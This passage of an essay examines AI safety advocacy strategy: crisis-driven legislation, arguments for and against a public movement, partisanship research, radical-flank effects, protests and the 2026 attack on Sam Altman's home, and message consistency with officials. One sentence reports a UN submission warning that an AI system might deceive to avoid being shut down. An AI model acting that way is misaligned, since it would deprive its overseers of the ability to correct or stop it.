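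The classic case is the American drug law of 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, but his bill had stalled. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress passed a version of Kefauver's bill by October. Its most important new rule required companies to prove that drugs worked, although thalidomide's problem was safety, because legislators had used the bill they already had.

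In a more recent example from California, Newsom had just signed two bills when Coxon resigned, both introduced in early 2025. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The coalition asked the Senate for independent audits, among other things, that same month. California legislators had argued over AI safety since 2024, with one bill vetoed and another signed into law, and they had sponsors, staff and text ready. The attack on Hugging Face may have made the new bills easier to sign, but legislators had done most of the work before it happened.

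Preparation alone is not enough. After a gunman killed twenty children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, senators had a familiar proposal to extend background checks to more gun sales, and around nine in ten Americans supported it. It failed in April 2013 with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Its opponents were well organised and cared about guns at every election, while most of its supporters had other priorities. Public concern about AI is currently closer to that of the proposal's supporters. People overwhelmingly favour safety rules, but only about 1% say AI decided their vote.

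The argument is also hard to disprove. So many draft bills circulate in Washington that almost any new law will resemble an earlier proposal. When a bill fails, supporters of the argument can almost always say that the groundwork hadn't been done. The argument would be more convincing if researchers listed the available proposals before a crisis and then checked which ones passed.

Even so, it gives safety groups a practical reason to keep briefing legislators in years when nothing seems to happen, because a crisis helps whoever has a text ready. The Center for AI Policy had a model licensing law, but the group closed in 2025, a year before the Senate might have wanted one. The companies did have a text ready. Their favourite proposal, federal preemption of state laws, was defeated 99–1 but was back in both the Senate and House drafts fourteen months later, in September 2026.

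## Can quiet lobbying and public campaigning work together?

Insiders usually write the bills that are ready when a crisis comes, and public campaigners can give legislators a reason to pass them. But a rowdy campaign may also embarrass the insiders, and some people who want strict rules for AI would rather not have such a campaign.

### The case against a movement, and the case for one

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, warned in September 2025 that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He gave four main reasons:

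- A movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, but the policies that would reduce AI risk change with the technology.
- Most recruits would care more about jobs, the environment or the power of big technology companies, and those causes would take over.
- Officials would discount public concern about AI if they learned that funders had cultivated it.
- Opponents would blame the whole field for its wildest protesters, and experts would lose the trust that gets them into meetings.

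Leicht doesn't mind ordinary people worrying about AI or acting on it, but he objects to organisations manufacturing their involvement. He would prefer a mix of narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as artists worried about copyright. He cites Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material, as a model.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had made the opposite case in 2023. She thought AI safety groups relied on insider methods largely out of habit, formed before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field would have listened. She compared the groups with campaigners for farm animals. The Good Food Institute welcomes the meat company Tyson's investment in alternatives to slaughter, while the Humane League campaigns against Tyson and more radical activists break into farms to film the conditions. That pressure gives companies a reason to deal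 with the politer groups. Elmore expected public pressure to help AI insiders too. Independent testers had to worry about losing access to a company's models, but a company facing public anger might beg them to test its models.

Elmore also had an answer to Leicht's point about changing demands. She thought campaigners should show what people want a law to achieve and leave the details to others. Leicht is right that a movement demanding a pause at the level of GPT-4 would look absurd today, but new models don't make Elmore's demand obsolete, because she wanted an indefinite halt until companies could proceed safely. Leicht's objection is much stronger against technical demands, such as a rule for any model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.

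AI campaigners have no good measure of progress. Road-safety campaigners could count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can tell whether the risk of extinction is falling. Mandatory incident reporting would help a little by giving campaigners incidents to count.

### Have other causes taken over?

The AI issue voters felt most strongly about in 2026 was data centres. The midterms produced dozens of local votes against data centres but no law on loss of control. This looks like what Leicht predicted, except that the movement arose mostly without AI safety groups. They could not have prevented it by staying quiet, and can only decide whether to work with it.

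Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm an alliance between groups with different worries about AI. He gave data centres' water use as an example of something the groups disagree about. PauseAI US admits anyone who accepts its proposed solution, whatever their reason for worrying. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks a very mixed movement can hold together if it has one goal, as climate campaigners do, but she isn't sure people worried about AI could agree on one.

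Even a group with a clear goal can't control how others describe it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the field's only way to get what it wants. It also describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 against the AI race. AI-generated coverage of the protest pictured a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS".

So far there isn't much of a movement to capture. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports that only a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join a march on Washington named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

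Leicht's warning about manufactured support is harder to test. He believes the Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws because senators thought the opposition was genuine, and that the industry could have dismissed that opposition if safety funders had organised it. Some groups now run this risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" as a typical title for ControlAI's videos with creators. A legislator who traces a burst of emails to a sponsored video may well give the emails less weight. In the midterms, though, politicians showed little sign of discounting public concern about AI.

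### Would campaigning make AI partisan?

Elmore considers polarization the biggest danger of public advocacy. She imagined Trump adopting the slogan "Pause AI" and his opponents rejecting it overnight. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines what made AI bills partisan in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022.

In December 2021, researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered their survey, a response rate of about 2%. Of all respondents, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern. But the parties disagreed about the remedy, with 67% of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

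Jacobson and colleagues also followed four cases in three states.

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Sponsors dropped a rule that the tools be free of bias and kept one on public access to information | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021: AI in hiring | The first law required notice and consent; an amendment made some employers report applicants' race | Bipartisan at first, then some Republican opposition |
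| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Insurers opposed civil-rights and consumer groups; no academics testified | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Six academics supported the bill, and users of the technology disagreed | Some Republican support |

Sponsors won over both parties more easily when they presented AI as a new problem, such as a "black box" nobody could inspect, than when they tied it to an old dispute about race. They also did better with light rules. In Idaho, bail insurers helped them, since the insurers would lose business if algorithms let more defendants go home without paying bail.

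Loss of control is a new problem that neither party is identified with, which gives safety groups an initial advantage. But they want binding standards, and even a tactful lobbyist may start a partisan fight by asking for rules that are strong enough. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted a weak rule to avoid a stronger one while Democrats hoped it was a first step. A group that wins votes from both parties for incident reporting may lose half of those votes when it asks for licensing.

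The survey also lends some support to Leicht's argument about expert standing. When legislators ranked seven kinds of adviser on AI's ethical and social implications, both parties put academics second on average. Such standing with both parties is rare, and academics could lose it if Republicans came to see them as activists.

This is thin evidence about public campaigns, though. The survey was small, the researchers looked only at bills that passed, and all of this happened before ChatGPT was released. None of the four cases involved a mass campaign, so they can't show whether one would have changed the votes.

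### Do radicals help moderates?

A movement's radical flank, its most confrontational part, might make moderates look sensible by comparison, or it might make the whole movement look dangerous. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate.

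Participants first read about a group whose aims and methods the researchers varied. In the animal-rights experiment, the group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and threw blood on delivery trucks, and in the latter version some also advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

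When the first group used radical methods, average support for the moderates was 5.25 instead of 5.01 in the animal-rights experiment, and 73.2 instead of 69.3 on the climate experiment's longer scale. Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations. That is more than the 0.08 Kalla and Broockman found for deep canvassing, but participants answered minutes after reading, and the effect might have faded. In the animal-rights experiment, radical methods also cut support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

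Radical aims did not have the same benefit. MIRI makes a huge demand by entirely peaceful means, so these experiments give little reason to think that its demand makes an audit law more popular. Radical methods also added almost nothing when the first group already had radical aims. Support for the moderates was 5.17 with radical methods and 5.12 without them. That pattern could be chance, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that disruptive protests for a total halt will help the moderates.

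The experiments probably overstate how much a radical flank helps moderates. As Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, participants read about two clearly separate groups in quick succession, which makes them easy to contrast. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if people can tell them apart, and he thinks shared funding makes that unlikely in AI safety. His concern is reasonable, since Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that FLI is PauseAI's largest single funder, and FLI also paid for IST's survey of national-security professionals. An official who dislikes PauseAI could use that connection to dismiss the survey.

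The evidence from real protests is more mixed. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, and the public disliked it. But according to Transformer, Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which more moderate groups gained influence and policy changed.

Insulate Britain declared in February 2022 that it had failed. Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* points out that Labour made insulation a core policy that April and the government announced a £1 billion scheme in November. But the fund supports this kind of protest and has an interest in claiming success. Energy bills also rose sharply in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, which gave politicians a strong reason to insulate houses even without the road blockades.

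In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) studied a similar British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences. Its small protests attracted a lot of attention. In April 2023 they received more press coverage than a peaceful climate march at least a hundred times the size of the group's largest protest. But in Factiva, a news database, the most common label for articles about Just Stop Oil was "Civil Unrest", followed by crime and legal action. The *Daily Mail* used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles mentioning the group.

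Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil drew attention to oil and gas licences without turning the public against climate policy. They are less sure how it affected support for other climate activists, or whether it led the government to restrict protest. They note that surveys around real events have found only a very small radical flank effect. In one survey, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

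Nearly everyone in Britain had already heard of climate change, so Just Stop Oil could do little to raise awareness of it. Protesters could raise awareness more with AI, because far fewer people think about losing control of it. But many people might then first hear about that risk through a disruptive protest, such as someone gluing themselves to a road.

### From hunger strikes to a firebomb

The hunger strikes of 2025 were confrontational but peaceful. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest. Others fasted in India and the San Francisco Bay Area, where Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's headquarters. The strikes got press coverage, but the companies carried on with their work.

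In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Stop AI's other co-founder was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. According to Goldman, the co-founder had allegedly assaulted a fellow leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. Goldman also reports that he was still missing in April. Both founders had once belonged to PauseAI. "I kicked them out," Elmore said, because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025 and remains committed to non-violence.

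On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly gone to threaten to burn down the building. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing.

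The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home had used public forums run by PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said he had posted 34 messages in about two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. Its moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. Stop AI said he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting after being told firmly that it would. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack the same day, in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

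Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety groups, blamed talk of imminent extinction, which she told Goldman can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating campaigners for regulation as violent extremists. He thought ignoring their concerns could make violence more likely.

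PauseAI argues that peaceful groups protect the public, because frightened people would otherwise act alone with nobody to restrain them. The suspect's case gives this little support, since he had found two such groups, both had objected to violence, and he allegedly attacked anyway, though nobody can count the people these groups did restrain. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of the non-profit Kairos, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he didn't think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community, but wanted it to consider how to stop people from developing extremist ideas. Groups that tell people they may soon die could start by explaining, just as prominently, why violence would be wrong and wouldn't stop the AI race.

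The attack certainly took up the peaceful campaigners' time. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and had to answer questions about the suspect. But five months later senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, so the attack evidently hadn't made lawmakers unwilling to work on the subject.

People outside the field may not distinguish between protesters. In July, two groups that campaign against big technology companies left body bags outside OpenAI's headquarters to protest against its work for the Pentagon (Dellinger, 2026, *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ*). In August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

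*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, September 2026) describes how one company has also reacted to campaigners. If companies come to see all campaigners as a security problem, researchers who also go on marches may find it harder to work with those companies.

### Can a group tell officials and voters different things?

A group that addresses both the public and ministries may be tempted to talk about extinction in public and about something milder in ministries. Many think tanks use the milder message with both. Charbel of CeSIA writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss extinction freely with him obscure it in public. CeSIA did this too when it removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional. He now considers that a mistake.

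Charbel searched the 1,534 submissions to the UN consultation and found the word "cyber" in 518 and "takeover" in only one, though an organisation can describe a takeover without using the word. A reader who checked the submissions found 108 on loss of control or similar concerns, and pointed to the one in which the African Union warned that an AI system might use deception to avoid being shut down.

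Charbel then reread 64 submissions that his software had tagged as concerning AI that pursues its own goals. About nine of them, or 0.6% of all submissions, clearly discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. This doesn't prove self-censorship, because most of the other organisations may not believe that AI could kill everyone.

His account of a joint submission to an international consultation is better evidence, because he knew what the organisations thought. About ten civil-society groups, which he says take catastrophic risk seriously in private, wrote a text that referred to "unacceptable risks" without naming one. They feared that an official who disagreed about a particular risk would ignore the rest. Charbel pushed them to be specific and hesitated for two weeks before CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

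He still defends tact in some first meetings. An official may have only half an hour but be able to approve whistleblower protection, which they can support without any opinion on extinction. A visitor who opens with extinction may spend the whole meeting on an argument they didn't need to win that day. Leaving extinction out is not deceptive unless the official asks what the visitor is really worried about and gets an evasive answer.

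But tact can also produce weak policy. Charbel warns that officials who were never told the reason for a recommendation can't defend it once it becomes inconvenient. Audiences also compare what they're told, which is why ControlAI gives every party the same message, including the word "extinction". A minister's aide can quickly find a group's adverts and fundraising appeals. A group can safely change the order, length and examples to suit its audience, but it shouldn't give officials a lower estimate of the danger than it gives donors, or hide that it wants a halt.

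An organisation that wants to keep a measured voice can invite a blunter speaker to address officials without having to endorse that speaker's estimate of the risk. AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside international AI summits, has had policymakers listen to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%. Charbel says some of the policymakers were shaken.

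### Who makes the large demand, and who negotiates?

The simplest way to divide the work is for groups such as PauseAI and MIRI to demand a halt while others negotiate for audits or incident reports. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, finds hope in the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing public support. But the abolitionists had more time than campaigners who expect superintelligence soon. The ban on the trade came twenty years after their main committee was founded in 1787, and ending slavery took about three more decades.

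Some simple arithmetic shows when the large demand might help the negotiators. Suppose an audit law would cost an AI company *c*, and a halt would cost it *C*. The company thinks a halt has probability *p* if it blocks the audit law and *q* if it lets the law pass. It should give way if

*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *C*.

Suppose audits would cost a company $50 million and a halt would cost it $100 billion (both figures are invented). The company should accept audits if that lowers the chance of a halt by more than 0.05 percentage points. So even a demand that is very unlikely to succeed can help the negotiators, as Elmore expects.

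But the company gains nothing by accepting audits if the pressure for a halt stays the same, because *p* and *q* are then equal. PauseAI would presumably keep campaigning after an audit law passed, so the company would have to hope that voters and legislators lost interest. This bargain is uncomfortable for MIRI, because the company would be agreeing to audits because they made a halt less likely, though someone who thinks good audits would be enough can accept it happily.

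A small law could also make a halt more likely if it required incident reports and they revealed something alarming. Companies would then have a reason to resist reporting beyond its modest cost, and MIRI would have more reason to want it.

Negotiators and public campaigners can easily undermine each other. If a senator asks a negotiator whether a halt is a crazy idea, a dismissive answer hurts the campaigners' case, while an enthusiastic one makes the negotiator look like a campaigner. The best reply is probably to be honest about the danger and then say what the senator could do this year. Campaigners can also do damage by calling every modest bill a betrayal. MIRI avoided this when it praised Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, although it wanted far more.

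Officials who discovered that the same people had secretly planned both the angry protest and the reasonable compromise would feel deceived. Leicht wants funders to avoid movement-building altogether. A less drastic remedy is to publish who funds whom and let the protesters and the negotiators make their own decisions. Groups also need a clear rule for expelling people who advocate violence, and should enforce it before the press raises the issue.

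The negotiators also have to agree on what to ask for. Charbel observes that industry lobbyists have an easier job because they all want less regulation, while safety groups make different demands. He admires the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which persuaded hundreds of organisations to make one demand. It won a Nobel Peace Prize and a treaty, though no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. For AI, he suggests that red lines could be a shared demand, since more than 200 of the UN submissions called for them without coordinating. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September similarly agreed on a list of minimum standards. Many of its members were narrow groups with their own constituencies, much as Leicht had recommended.

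Groups can assign quiet lobbying and public campaigning to different people only if there are enough people to do both. Charbel points out that international institutions are wary of organisations that only do advocacy, which is a good reason to keep the two jobs apart. But he estimates that about five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about AI safety. With so few, the same person may well write the private memos and give the television interviews.
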